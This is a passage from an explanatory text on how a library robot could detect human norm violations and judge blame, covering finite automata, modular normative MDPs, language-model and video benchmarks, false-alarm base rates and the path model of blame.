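The basic algorithm also doesn't track how much time has passed. If a phone starts ringing and keeps ringing, nothing changes after the first ring, so the program has nothing to re-examine. The algorithm would need to be extended to detect violations of a rule that a phone must stop ringing within a certain time.

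### Norms with deadlines

A finite automaton, also known as a finite-state machine, is a device that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows a table to move between them. A program can compile many norms about timing into automata. Take the norm that a ringing phone must be silent at the next time step or the one after:

| Present state | If the phone is silent | If the phone is ringing |
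|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Stay in "quiet" | Go to "one ring" |
| One ring | Go to "quiet" | Go to "two rings" |
| Two rings | Go to "quiet" | Report a violation |

At each step, the monitor reads one cell of the table and moves to the state given there. It doesn't need to store any other history, so the work per step stays the same all day. It needs a separate copy of the automaton for each phone. For a five-minute limit with one step per second, the table would need about 300 rows, so a designer would normally add a counter instead.

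A running monitor has seen only part of what will happen, so sometimes it can't yet give a verdict. Dastani and colleagues mention a version of temporal logic for such incomplete records, in which a formula can be true, false or undecided. "Nobody ever takes a call in here" becomes false at the first call and is undecided until then. "The phone falls silent eventually" can become true but never false, so such a norm needs a deadline.

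An automaton can end up in the wrong state if the robot misses an event. If a passing book trolley drowns out the phone for one step, the automaton returns to "quiet" and starts counting again, so the phone can ring for three more steps before the robot reports it. Compiling a long formula can also produce an enormous table.

Another objection, which Dastani and colleagues report, is that defining interactions as fixed sequences of states restricts people more than necessary and makes exceptions harder to handle. For example, an automaton that expects every borrower to scan her card before taking a book would report a violation if the librarian had written down the loan by hand instead.

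### Testing the robot's own goals first

If a robot plans mainly from its present prescriptions, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest it could, it can also quickly test each goal against them before making a plan. In a context with eight prescriptions, this takes at most eight comparisons per goal, and if the robot rejects a goal, it doesn't have to examine any of the million plans that might have achieved it.

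A plan with an acceptable goal can still include an unacceptable action, such as taking a picture in Jackson and colleagues' washroom example. The robot therefore still has to look up the prohibitions on each action in its plan. A six-step plan takes six lookups in the index, and if any of them returns a prohibition, the robot has to plan again.

The test also makes the robot ask too often. For example, recharging its battery matches no prescription because nobody requires it, but nobody objects to it either. Adding permissions to the list would prevent such questions, but there may be a great many permissions to add.

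A check on the robot's goals covers only those it is considering for itself, so it cannot detect other people's forbidden acts. A robot that relied on this check alone could behave perfectly in the library and still fail to notice someone tearing pages out of a book.

### A separate plan for each set of active norms

Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, apply the idea of loading only the active norms to planning. Their Modular Normative Markov Decision Process replaces one huge MDP with many small ones. Before the robot starts work, a program carries out these steps:

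1. It builds an MDP for the robot's task alone, with no norms.
2. It looks for sets of norms that can be active in the same state.
3. Where norms in a set conflict, it keeps the one with the highest priority.
4. For each set, it makes a version of the task MDP in which breaking one of the remaining norms carries a penalty. The reward for each move is the original reward plus the penalty, which is a negative number.
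5. It solves every version and stores the resulting policies.

As it works, the robot checks which norms are active in its current state, retrieves the policy for that set of norms, and takes the action the policy gives. When the active norms change, it switches to another policy. If someone adds or changes a norm, the program only has to recompute the policies for sets that include it.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car and four parallel highways. The norms covered driving directions, speed limits and a stop sign. The car slowed where a low limit applied and obeyed the stop sign. When they added a hospital emergency, a permission to drive fast and pass the sign took priority over the other norms, and the car ignored both the speed limit and the stop sign.

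Because each policy covers only the norms active in one place, the robot can make poor choices about where to go next. In one run, the car headed for the second highway and then had to loop back to the third, because the policy it was following didn't include the second highway's driving direction. In the worst case, two policies send the robot back and forth forever. This would happen if the policy for the reading room sent a robot through the café and the policy for the café sent it back. To break the loop, the robot checks whether it is repeating the same action in the same state. If so, it switches to a policy that covers the norms of both places.

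They compared the modular method with a single MDP that included all the norms, and averaged the results over 50 random trials. The single MDP's computing time grew exponentially with the number of norms, and above 20 norms they couldn't compute it on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The modular method's computing time grew as a power of the number of norms, roughly the square if at most two norms could interact and roughly the cube if at most three could.

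Suppose there are 20 norms, of which at most two are ever active together. The program needs one MDP with no norms, 20 with one norm and 190 with two, or 211 in all, each the size of the original task. The single MDP would be about a million times that size, so the modular method has about 5,000 times fewer states. If three norms can be active together, it needs 1,351 small MDPs, which is still nearly 800 times fewer states. These figures compare state counts, not measured times.

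The robot earned somewhat less reward with the modular method than with the single MDP, possibly because of the loops. A policy that ignored norms did much worse than either as the number of norms grew, because the penalties added up.

It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to a real library. The trials used random norms, whereas real ones come in clusters. If 20 norms all hold throughout the reading room, they form about a million overlapping sets, and the published procedure builds an MDP for every one. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that if all norms interact, their method is no better than the single MDP. A designer could avoid much of this computation by building policies only for the sets of norms that are active together. The reading room might need one policy for ordinary days and another for parties.

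### Too little time or too narrow a view

All these methods assume that the robot can find its active norms in time. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) adds a decision tree to find them. At each point in the tree, the robot answers a question about its surroundings, and the answer determines the next question. The program learns which questions to ask first from people's ratings of norms in various situations. The most useful first question was whether there was any danger. In a balanced tree with a thousand points, the robot needs about ten questions to find its norms.

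Krishnamoorthy reports that the tree was orders of magnitude faster to search than a plain table of situations and used orders of magnitude less memory. However, he generated the situations at random, and a plain table is a weak baseline. Uneven trees took longer to search but were still much faster than the table.

The tree is most useful to a robot with limited time or a blocked view, because every point in it stores a provisional set of norms. In one example, the robot first checks whether the hallway is on fire, then whether its owner is there, and then whether the owner is walking towards the fire. If smoke hides the owner, the robot can't make the second check, so it follows the norm it has reached so far and puts out the fire. This is a reasonable default, but if the owner is walking towards the fire, the robot neglects the more important norm of protecting its owner.

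When the robot encounters something that isn't in the tree, it uses the most similar thing that is. If it has seen its owner cook in the kitchen but has never seen a guest do so, it applies the owner's norms to the guest. This works for cooking, but it could cause a monitor to miss a violation, such as a guest looking through every drawer in the house, which only the owner is allowed to do.

More time doesn't help when the robot can't observe what a norm is about. Dastani and colleagues use the term partial monitor for a monitor that can't tell some courses of events apart. In the library, a silenced phone looks the same as an unsilenced one that nobody calls, so a robot could never detect every violation of "silence your phone when you come in".

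They say a designer can either gather more information, such as by having the robot ask visitors at the door, or weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation. For example, a robot with a good microphone can detect every violation of "Phones must not ring", but a visitor who left her phone on and happened to get no calls doesn't violate this norm. A designer may accept this to get a reliable monitor, but the robot should also keep the original norm, because it will need that norm to explain what a visitor whose phone rang should have done.

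Several partial monitors can also work together. To detect someone leaving with a book they haven't borrowed, a robot at the exit needs the loan records from the desk. Dastani and colleagues describe a formal framework for combining monitors and formally verifying whether the combination detects every violation of a given norm. In the worst case, this takes about as much computation as checking a whole program against a temporal logic formula, so designers would normally do it in advance.

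A robot's other tasks may also limit what it sees. While the library robot reshelves books, it has its back to the readers. Dastani and colleagues note that an agent's own goals can conflict with its monitoring task and that this problem deserves attention.

Another way to save effort comes from computer security, where programs protect a network by looking for signs of known attacks or for departures from normal behaviour. A robot could use the second method by learning what people usually do in a library and checking its norms only when something unusual happens. If one event in twenty is unusual, this saves 95 percent of the comparisons. But the robot would miss violations that have become common, such as phone calls in a library where half the visitors make them. It would also spend time checking harmless novelties, such as a reader standing on one leg.

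### How quickly people notice

Malle and Scheutz write that people detect norm violations within a few hundred milliseconds. If so, people can't be checking every norm they know one by one. The claim goes back to *Right or Wrong?* (Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues, 2009), which recorded the brain activity of 43 Dutch men as they read statements of opinion, not as they observed norm violations.

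Twenty-one of the men belonged to a strict Christian party, which at that time admitted only men, and 22 were non-religious voters with opposing views. They read statements one word at a time on a screen. One word in each statement determined whether the reader would agree, such as "acceptable" in "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action". Van Berkum and colleagues compared the men's electrical brain activity after words that clashed with their values and after words that fitted them.

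The two differed at 200 to 250 milliseconds after the deciding word appeared, again at around 400 and again at 500 to 650. The groups showed the same pattern for opposite statements. There was no difference when the same words came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", so the words alone did not cause it.

This is good evidence that people start to evaluate a statement before they have finished reading it. It is much weaker evidence about norm violations, because the men were comparing statements with their own values, whereas a norm depends on what a community demands. The differences, of about half a microvolt, are also averages over many statements and people, so they don't show that a man had reached a verdict after 200 milliseconds. The men took just over a second on average to answer. The analysis left out a third of the responses, mainly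 because they were moderate or went against the usual view of the man's group. When Van Berkum and colleagues included the moderate responses, the differences became smaller.

The readers also had a head start because they knew the topic before the deciding word appeared. Hundrieser and Mattes (2021), in *Predicting Participants' Attitudes from Patterns*, trained a program to predict people's answers from their brain activity as they read sentences such as "Wars are acceptable". It could predict the answer starting 180 milliseconds after "acceptable" appeared, and the person's attitude to war earlier in the sentence, starting 170 milliseconds after "wars". Much of the evaluation may therefore be complete before the deciding word appears.

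More recently, Salvador, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to what a robot has to do. In *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, they asked Japanese and American students to rate behaviour in particular places, such as singing in a hospital. Among the 375 people analysed, the neural response to norm-violating behaviour peaked about 430 milliseconds after the word for the behaviour appeared. *Influence of perceived social support on detection of social norm violation*, a 2024 study, likewise found a larger response to social norm violations between 250 and 450 milliseconds.

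Both studies measured the N400, a brain response that also occurs when a word makes no sense in its sentence, as in "He took his coffee with cream and dog". The response may therefore show only that people found the behaviour unexpected. Salvador and colleagues found no difference between weak and strong violations, which is easier to explain if the response reflects surprise rather than disapproval. On this reading, people notice that something is unusual before working out whether it breaks a norm, much like the security program that looks for departures from normal behaviour.

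Some evidence suggests that moral violations involve more than surprise. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people read short texts and found that a brain response to moral violations began earlier than the response to words that made no sense. They conclude that people process the two in partly different ways. The study only tested reading, whereas people watching a real room also have to work out what everyone is doing.

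The 430 milliseconds also exclude the time people need to recognise the context. The students in Salvador and colleagues' study saw the name of the place almost four seconds before the behaviour and a picture of it two seconds before, so they had plenty of time to activate the norms for a hospital before they read "singing". A robot has the same advantage if it loads its norm bundle when it enters a place, rather than waiting until a phone rings to work out where it is.

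## Recognising a violation in what the robot sees and hears

A norm monitor compares events with norms, but a robot's camera and microphone deliver only a stream of images and sound. Before the monitor can report that a reader took a phone call, other programs have to find where the call begins and ends in that stream and then label it as a call. The monitor accepts their output as fact, even if they get one of these steps wrong.

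### Cutting the stream into events

Malle and Scheutz use this sentence as an example: Paul got fired and, in response, entered the personnel manager's office and shot her. It describes three events, and only the last breaks a norm. A program that treated the sentence as one event might detect a violation but could not identify which event broke the norm. The program still has to keep the other two events, because either could have justified the shooting. Neither does, though Malle and Scheutz note that the case would be different if the manager had been holding two hostages in her office.

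A program misses other violations when it divides the stream into events that are too short. Suppose a library visitor takes a book from a shelf, walks to the exit and steps outside. The library allows each of these actions, but together they break a norm if she hasn't borrowed the book. The robot therefore needs to recognise both short events and the longer ones they make up.

In another of their examples, Sarah fakes an injury after a car accident. An actor may fake an injury on stage, but the accident suggests an insurance claim, where doing so is forbidden. The verb "shot" suggests a serious violation in almost any context. Malle and Scheutz propose that a program start by assuming that such verbs indicate a violation and then look for mitigating information. A program that relied on the verb alone would also report a violation if a photographer entered the manager's office and shot her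 portrait.

This task looks easy with sentences because the writer has already divided the action into events. Malle and Scheutz expect that in video the relevant event will be harder to find but cues about context will be easier to pick up, especially if the robot works in only a few kinds of place. A designer could have the robot start a new event whenever someone moves to another part of the room, picks something up, or starts or stops talking. With forty readers, many of these events overlap, so the robot also has to keep track of who is doing what.

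### One act, several descriptions

Suppose a reading room allows quiet speech but forbids phone calls and disturbing other readers. A woman answers her phone and talks in a low voice. The robot could describe this in at least three ways:

| Description | What the robot has to find out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She spoke | Whether the voice is hers, and how loud it is | No violation |
| She took a call | Whether she is talking to someone on the phone | Violation |
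| She disturbed the readers | Whether anyone lost concentration because of her | Violation if someone did |

Suppose a woman makes a phone call in a library reading room where calls are banned. A robot that stores only "she spoke" will miss the violation. So will one that stores only "she disturbed the readers" if she is alone in the room, because there is nobody to disturb. The robot still needs to detect disturbance, since two friends who whisper for an hour aren't making a call but may disturb the people next to them. It should therefore keep every description it has evidence for and compare each with the active norms. It should also record when several descriptions refer to the same act, so that it doesn't accuse the woman of two offences for one call.

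The more abstract descriptions are usually less certain because they depend on more inferences. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*. A robot's support for the claim that an object has a sharp edge is 0.95, and its support for the claim that it is working in a kitchen is 1, meaning it is certain. Its rule that such objects can be used for cutting has a support of 0.8. Its support for "this can cut a tomato" is therefore 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.76. A claim that someone disturbed the readers needs a longer chain of inferences, from a sound to a voice, then to a call, and then to the people who looked up.

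In the same proposal, one added detail can reverse a verdict. Before carrying a knife to someone, the robot compares its plan with situations it already knows. The closest match is a person who comes up behind someone and hits them with a baseball bat, with a similarity score of 0.4465, so the robot rejects the plan. When it adds a spoken warning, the closest match becomes a cook who warns others while carrying a hot saucepan, and the robot goes ahead. The rejection is fragile because surprising someone from behind with flowers scored almost as high against the original plan, at 0.4285, so a slightly different description might have made the unannounced knife look acceptable.

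If the robot's vision program reports that a visitor "stole" a book, the report implies that she took it on purpose, which the robot should establish only when it judges blame. The description "left with a book that has no loan record" is enough for the monitor to make an event judgment, and it allows that she may have forgotten to check the book out.

### What NormBank supplies

To use these descriptions, a robot needs norms that are equally specific about circumstances. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects about 155,000 norms in text form. Annotators received a setting and a behaviour, and specified the circumstances in which people would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. These included the person's role and age, the time of day, and what else the person was doing. For example, people may generally drink soda while working, and a waiter may generally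 drink soda, but a waiter may not drink soda while working.

NormBank is most useful to a norm monitor as a guide to what to look for. For example, if a customer and a barista are both drinking coffee in a café, the robot has to know each person's role before it can judge either of them.

The collection is less reliable for judging whether behaviour violates a norm. Its "unexpected" label covers both behaviour that people forbid and behaviour that would only surprise them. A monitor that treated the label as a prohibition would report people for behaviour that is merely odd. When other people checked a sample, they judged only about half the entries fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace some disagreements to differences in experience, such as whether the person knew a Cambodian New Year custom. All the annotators lived in the United States in 2022. A language model that Ziems and colleagues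 trained on the collection chose the right label for 75 percent of combinations of setting and behaviour absent from its training data.

### Language models as norm monitors

A language model can compare a written description with norms stated in plain sentences, so nobody has to translate either into logic. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on 80 generated stories about a family of four at home. Each story was a list of 6 to 30 events, such as "Emily entered the study". The models received each story with ten household norms and had to identify any that the family had violated. Three people also judged each story, and their majority view counted as correct.

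ChatGPT-4 was right 86 percent of the time, Mixtral 81 percent and Llama 2 58 percent. ChatGPT-4 reported a violation in only 4 percent of the cases without one, but it missed 51 percent of the violations. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases involved a violation, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79 percent, only 7 points below ChatGPT-4. Some of the misses may have been cautious answers, because He and colleagues counted "cannot be determined" as "no".

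ChatGPT-4 made no mistakes about the norm against entering an occupied bathroom, but it was right only 71 percent of the time about the norm against disturbing the father in his study. This may be because the stories state who enters a room, but the model has to infer whether that disturbed anyone. That can't be the only difficulty, since the model did even worse, at 62.5 percent, on a concrete norm about keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator.

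The test also left out the hardest parts of a robot's job. The stories were already divided into events, and the prompt to the models stated where everyone was at the start and that anything not mentioned had not happened. A robot can't assume that nothing happened beyond what it observed, because people do many things while it is looking elsewhere.

These models are now out of date, and a later test produced much higher scores. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 written stories and 30 comic strips of the same stories, with eight questions about each. The stories involved familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not jumping a queue. GPT-4o, which is also no longer a recent model, made 3 mistakes in 240 answers about the text (98.75 percent correct) and 18 in 240 about the comics (92.5 percent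 correct).

The scores probably overstate how well the models would do in a real room. GPT-4o generated both the stories and the comics. In four of the six versions of each story, a bystander also praises or criticises someone, which makes it easier to tell whether that person broke a norm, but a robot often has to decide before anyone reacts.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, question whether even accurate detection of the kind He and colleagues tested is enough, because agents should sometimes break norms. They did not experiment on language models. In their example, a robot guide dog disobeys a command to cross because a car is running a red light. A detector would correctly report the disobedience, but punishing the dog would be a mistake.

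They propose a procedure that separates the finding from the response. For each event, the program:

1. records who did what, when and in what context, with the evidence for it
2. works out which norms apply in that context
3. lists the norms that the event breaks
4. looks again at the record if information is missing or inconsistent, and repeats the comparison if the context changes
5. decides how to respond, using a separate policy that takes any justification or excuse into account

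The violation stays on record even if the policy waives the penalty. For a robot, this keeps a good reason for an act from changing the judgment of whether a violation occurred. A guide dog that disobeys for a good reason has still disobeyed, and whether anyone should object is a later question. The proposal assumes that whoever runs the procedure makes no mistakes.

### From stories to video

Vision-language models could judge scenes directly, without the written record. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether they understand norms in physical settings. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe. The model chooses the best next action and the best reason for it, and marks which of the other actions would be sensible.

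The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason in 53.7 percent of cases, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Without the video it scored 22.1 percent, less than it would have by choosing the same option every time. More than 70 percent of the errors that Rezaei and colleagues examined came from reasoning about norms, and less than 25 percent from misperceiving the scene. These scores are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. The test also has no sound, so it is a poor guide for a library robot whose main task is to notice noise.

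Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *NoRA* that an earlier test counts some poor answers as correct. For a video of someone mowing a lawn, the accepted answer is about cleaning up later and ignores safety around the mower. Their own test has 1,420 clips and gives the model no answers to choose from. The model has to list the visible facts, the reasons those facts provide, and the actions those reasons support. Its overall score is the cube root of the product of its scores for actions, facts, and the links between them. A model that scores 0.9 on actions and facts but 0.3 on links gets 0.62 overall.

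Li and colleagues found that models often name plausible actions and relevant facts but have trouble connecting them. A monitor with this weakness might correctly report a phone call but cite the wrong reader as evidence. People also disagreed about what to do. Two annotators working independently on the same clips had an agreement of 0.81 on the list of reasonable actions but 0.61 on the one to choose. Humans may therefore score highly on EgoNormia partly because Rezaei and colleagues had two people check every question and resolved any disagreements themselves.

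A small experiment in *EgoGapBench* (2026) points to a problem that matters more for detecting violations. When the options for 543 EgoNormia questions included something a person in the video was doing, models chose it much more often and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action had no such effect. The models seem to choose what people are doing when asked what someone should do. A monitor with the same tendency would accept a violation because someone in view is committing it.

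| Test | What the model does | Best model score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Finds violations in written stories | 86% | Set the answers |
| Rezaei and colleagues, 2025 (history) | Chooses an action and a reason from video | 53.7% | 92.4% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026 (older models) | Answers questions about comic strips | 92.5% | Set the answers |
| *NormViz* (2026) | Judges whether behaviour in an image is acceptable in a given country | 25.3% | – |
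| *NormAct* (2026) | States the norm that a scene calls for | 67.3% | – |
| *NormGym* | Completes a task while following a norm it has to discover | 55.3% | 88% |

The scores aren't comparable because the tasks are too different. The NormViz figure is "group accuracy", which usually means a model has to get every item in a related set right, so accuracy on single images is probably much higher. Only one of the researchers judged the NormAct answers. NormGym includes the most recent model of the group, Claude Opus 5, but tests whether a model follows norms, not whether it notices others breaking them.

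NormViz is the closest to an event judgment. Models did better on it with text alone than with the image, which suggests that part of the problem is turning pixels into a description. Even under these easier conditions, the best score was 45.3 percent. In NormGym, a language model given the norm in advance succeeded about 90 percent of the time, roughly as often as people who had to discover it.

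It therefore makes sense to use a vision-language model for events the same way as for contexts. The model answers factual questions, such as whether the woman by the window is talking into a phone, and the monitor compares the answers with the robot's own stored norms. The model's answers still depend on a judgment about what counts as disturbing someone.

### Why most reports can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it speaks up, because violations are rare. Suppose a robot observes 10,000 events, of which 50 are violations. It catches 90 percent of the violations and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the other events:

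| | Events | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Other events | 9,950 | about 498 | about 9,452 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 543 | about 9,457 |

Only 45 of about 543 reports are correct, or one in twelve. If the robot rebuked someone after every report, eleven of every twelve people it rebuked would have done nothing wrong.

The false alarm rate matters more here than the share of violations caught. Even if the robot caught all 50 violations, less than a tenth of its reports would be correct. For half its reports to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.45 percent. This is hard when the monitor compares each event with many norms. If each comparison had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, 50 comparisons would produce a false alarm for about 4.9 percent of innocent events. Checking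 only active norms therefore reduces false reports as well as saving time.

Test scores can hide the problem because tests contain a high proportion of violations. In He and colleagues' stories, where about a fifth of the cases were violations, roughly three quarters of ChatGPT-4's reports were correct. At the same error rates, it would make about 25 true reports and 398 false ones in the example above, so only about one in seventeen would be correct.

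A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it has the same error rates, it confirms about 41 of the 45 true reports and only 25 of the false ones, so 62 percent of the remaining reports are correct. Running the same model on the same image again isn't an independent check, because a reader resting her cheek on her hand may look as if she is on the phone every time. A microphone that picks up no voice from her direction is much better evidence that she isn't.

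Until it has such evidence, the robot should treat a report as a reason to look again or ask a question. Asking "Is that your phone ringing?" only briefly interrupts an innocent reader, whereas telling her "You are breaking the library's rules" embarrasses her in front of others. When one report in twelve is correct, speaking up is worthwhile only if stopping a violation does at least eleven times as much good as bothering an innocent person does harm. Clearing a blocked fire exit easily does that much good, but stopping a whisper doesn't.

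False reports also create a problem for Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure, which treats any violation as deliberate disobedience unless the evidence fits another category. If the robot mistakenly records a reader making a call and nobody corrects the record, she will have no reason to give for a call she never made, and the procedure will class her with people who break rules for their own convenience.

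### The letter and the purpose of a norm

A monitor can describe an act correctly and compare it with the right norm, yet produce a judgement that most people would find foolish. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) attribute this to the difference between the letter of a norm and its spirit, which is the purpose and limits that people understand without being told.

Some acts break the letter of a norm but not its purpose. If a reader collapses in the library, the paramedics will talk loudly, and no reasonable person would report them. As they carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop, people in each place should make way for them, even though the norms there usually differ. But an electrician urgently repairing the building's wiring should carry on working. It would be hard to cover all this with a list of exceptions to the silence norm, because the emergency changes what people should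 do in several contexts at once.

An action can also comply with a rule's wording and still violate the norm, and a monitor that checks only the wording would miss it. A shopper brings twelve enormous cases of bottles to a checkout for "12 items or less". A guest sees a plate of cookies with a sign saying "Take One" and takes the whole plate. In the reading room, someone could hold a loud video call on a laptop, which a ban on phone calls does not literally cover.

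Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot could learn these purposes just from watching behaviour or from people's approval and disapproval. People rarely reprimand someone who follows the letter of a norm but ignores its purpose. Instead they roll their eyes or trust that person less, and these reactions are harder for a robot to detect and interpret. Arnold and Scheutz also ask how many examples a program would need to learn what "wait for your turn" means in every setting.

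Arnold and Scheutz recommend combining explicit norms with learning from data. The robot would recognise cases of a norm by overlapping features, none of which has to be present every time. For example, customers usually pay at a counter with a till, but a clerk may also take payments at a table outside the shop. Someone who carries goods out to that table hasn't broken the norm of paying before leaving, even though she has left the building. Arnold and Scheutz don't provide a program that does this.

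A robot that considers purposes is also easier to talk out of reporting a real violation. People who break norms often claim that nobody was hurt or that they were serving a higher purpose, and some are lying. Arnold and Scheutz suggest explicitly limiting what a robot may reason about. For instance, a grocery robot would not be allowed to work out medical protocols for a customer who has fainted, although a doctor at the scene might have to.

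A cautious library robot would use a norm's purpose mainly as a reason not to accuse someone. If an act breaks the letter of a norm but seems to serve its purpose or a more urgent one, the robot can record the violation and ask a librarian before speaking to the person. The robot has weaker grounds for an accusation when an act follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose. The shopper with twelve cases may annoy everyone behind him, but the sign allows twelve items, and the robot can't be sure that the community demands anything more.

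## From violation to blame: the questions to ask and their order

An event judgment identifies which norm an event broke and sometimes who was involved. To judge blame, the robot also has to know which facts about that person matter and when it can stop looking for more. Malle and colleagues developed the path model of blame to explain how people do this, but a programmer could implement it almost unchanged.

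### The path model as a procedure

Once it has detected a violation, the robot works through these questions:

1. Did an agent cause the event? If not, nobody is to blame, and the robot stops.
2. Did the agent do it intentionally? If so, the robot goes on to question 3. If not, it skips to question 4.
3. What reasons did the agent have, and do they justify the act? The agent deserves little blame if they do and a lot if they don't. The robot stops here.
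4. Should the agent have prevented the event? If the agent had no such obligation, the robot stops without blaming anyone.
5. Could the agent have prevented it? If so, the agent is to blame for not doing so.

Asking the questions in order spares the robot some work it would do if it collected all five answers and added them up. Nobody has a reason for forgetting something, so the robot needs to look for reasons only if the act was intentional. Obligation comes before capacity because it usually takes less information to establish. A driver's role is enough to show that he ought to avoid hitting pedestrians, but to judge whether he could have braked in time, the robot needs to know what he saw, how fast he was going and the state of the road.

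The order is only a default. Someone who hears of a school shooting knows at once that a person did it, on purpose and without justification. If a robot first learns a person's reason for an act, it can treat the act as intentional without asking whether it was.

Question 1 involves more than physical causation. A toddler who answers a call by pressing a button on her mother's phone has caused a violation, but she can't understand the norm. Malle and colleagues count someone as a candidate for blame only if the norm applies to them and they can understand it, remember it and control their behaviour accordingly. A twelve-year-old may partly meet these conditions. People seem willing to blame machines as well. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, with 200 participants each, in which people blamed AI programs and humans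 about equally for the same work on bail decisions. Visitors may therefore blame the library robot itself if its beeping disturbs them.

The two phone owners go down different paths:

| Question | Owner who forgot | Owner who took the call |
|---|---|---|
| What broke a norm? | Her phone rang | She talked on the phone for several minutes |
| Did she cause it? | Yes, by leaving the sound on | Yes |
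| Did she do it intentionally? | No, she searches her bag to stop the noise | Yes, she answers and keeps talking |
| Do her reasons justify it? | Not asked | No, she is chatting with a friend |
| Should she have prevented it? | Yes, visitors must silence their phones | Not asked |
| Could she have prevented it? | Yes, she passed a large sign at the door | Not asked |
| Blame | Mild | Strong |

The robot has to ask the questions separately for each violation. Otherwise it might conclude that the second owner also let her phone ring intentionally, when she may have forgotten to silence it.

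The path model gets no more precise than the words "mild" and "strong". *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives formulas for intention and for the degree of blame, but leaves open how to combine them.

### One t-shirt, two paths

In Malle and Scheutz's shop example, one extra fact can determine whether the same act is judged intentional or unintentional. Most people assume that Sharon took the unpaid-for t-shirt intentionally, so a robot should start with a fairly strong presumption that she did, and look for information that would confirm or refute it.

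Suppose the robot learns that Sharon was homeless and needed a shirt. Her need is a reason for taking it, and people have reasons only for what they do intentionally, so this answers question 2 and makes the robot more certain that she stole the shirt. It also matters for question 3 because it gives the robot grounds to blame her less. Most people would find it easier to excuse someone who steals a shirt to wear than someone who steals one to sell.

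If the robot learns instead that Sharon forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, it moves to questions 4 and 5. Customers ought to check that they aren't wearing the shop's clothes, and she could have done so by looking down. She deserves some blame for carelessness, but much less than a thief. Malle and Scheutz say that a robot would likewise have to assign more disapproval to stealing a t-shirt than to taking one by accident.

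They suggest a simplified program might succeed by coding the parts of a sentence for this kind of information. In their example, the verb "forgot" implies an accident. But like "shot", it can mislead, as in "She forgot her wallet and took the shirt anyway".

In a real shop, the robot has no narrator it can trust. It would probably hear "I forgot" from Sharon, who has a motive to say so whether or not it is true, so it would need independent evidence, such as whether her own shirt is still hanging in the fitting room.

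### What people mean by "intentionally"

In 1997 Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied what ordinary people mean when they call an action intentional. Asked for a definition, people mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. When they judged actual cases, they also required skill. The following table applies these five components to the reader who takes a call:

| Component | Meaning | Evidence the robot might have |
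|---|---|---|
| Desire | She wants some outcome | She sounds pleased to hear from the caller and asks for news |
| Belief | She thinks the action will bring it about | She looks at the caller's name before she answers |
| Intention | She has decided to act | She says "I'll just take this" or puts on a headset |
| Skill | She can do it reliably, not just by luck | She answers with one practised movement |
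| Awareness | She knows what she is doing as she does it | She speaks into the phone and reacts to the replies |

Now suppose a book in her bag presses against the phone and answers the call, and the caller's voice comes out of the loudspeaker. A robot that relied on sound alone might report a phone call in both cases, but in this one it would have no evidence for any of the five components.

According to Malle and colleagues, people recognise typical intentional behaviour within a few hundred milliseconds, without going through the list each time. They often recognise it from the way someone moves or because the scene follows a familiar pattern. A robot could likewise presume that someone talking into a phone is doing so intentionally, and check the components only when something doesn't fit.

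The original findings have held up. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications of one of the 1997 studies, with 46 and 817 participants. People largely agreed on which behaviours were intentional, and there was no evidence that giving them a definition changed their ratings, which suggests that they already shared a concept. However, they rated behaviour as more intentional from the actor's perspective than from an observer's. A designer who collects such ratings to train a robot should therefore ask for the observer's perspective, which the robot will share.

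Malle and Nelson (2003) contrast the "bewildering variety" of legal terms for a guilty state of mind with people's consistent use of the everyday concept of intentionality, which they argue could make the legal terms clearer. Another advantage of the everyday concept for a library robot is that visitors will understand it.

The five components concern the action, and a person can perform an action intentionally without knowing that a rule forbids it. Suppose a tourist takes a call in the reading room because libraries at home allow it. If the robot asks only whether she took the call intentionally, it will look for a justification, find none and blame her heavily. If it asks whether she broke the rule intentionally, it will take the path for unintentional violations and ask whether she should and could have known the rule. Most people would probably think this fairer, at least if the only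 sign is in a language she can't read. The robot should therefore check whether she knew the rule before it chooses a path.

### Justifications and excuses

People seldom accept blame in silence. As In-Mind describes, they offer explanations and excuses, and others weigh these and revise their blame. Someone who offers a justification admits acting intentionally but claims to have had a good reason. Someone who offers an excuse denies one of the other conditions for blame, for example by saying that she didn't mean to do it or couldn't have prevented it. The path model tells the robot which of its answers each reply would change:

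| What the visitor says | Question it concerns | What the robot could check |
|---|---|---|
| "That isn't my phone." | Cause | Where the sound came from |
| "I forgot it was on." | Intention | Whether she tried to silence it |
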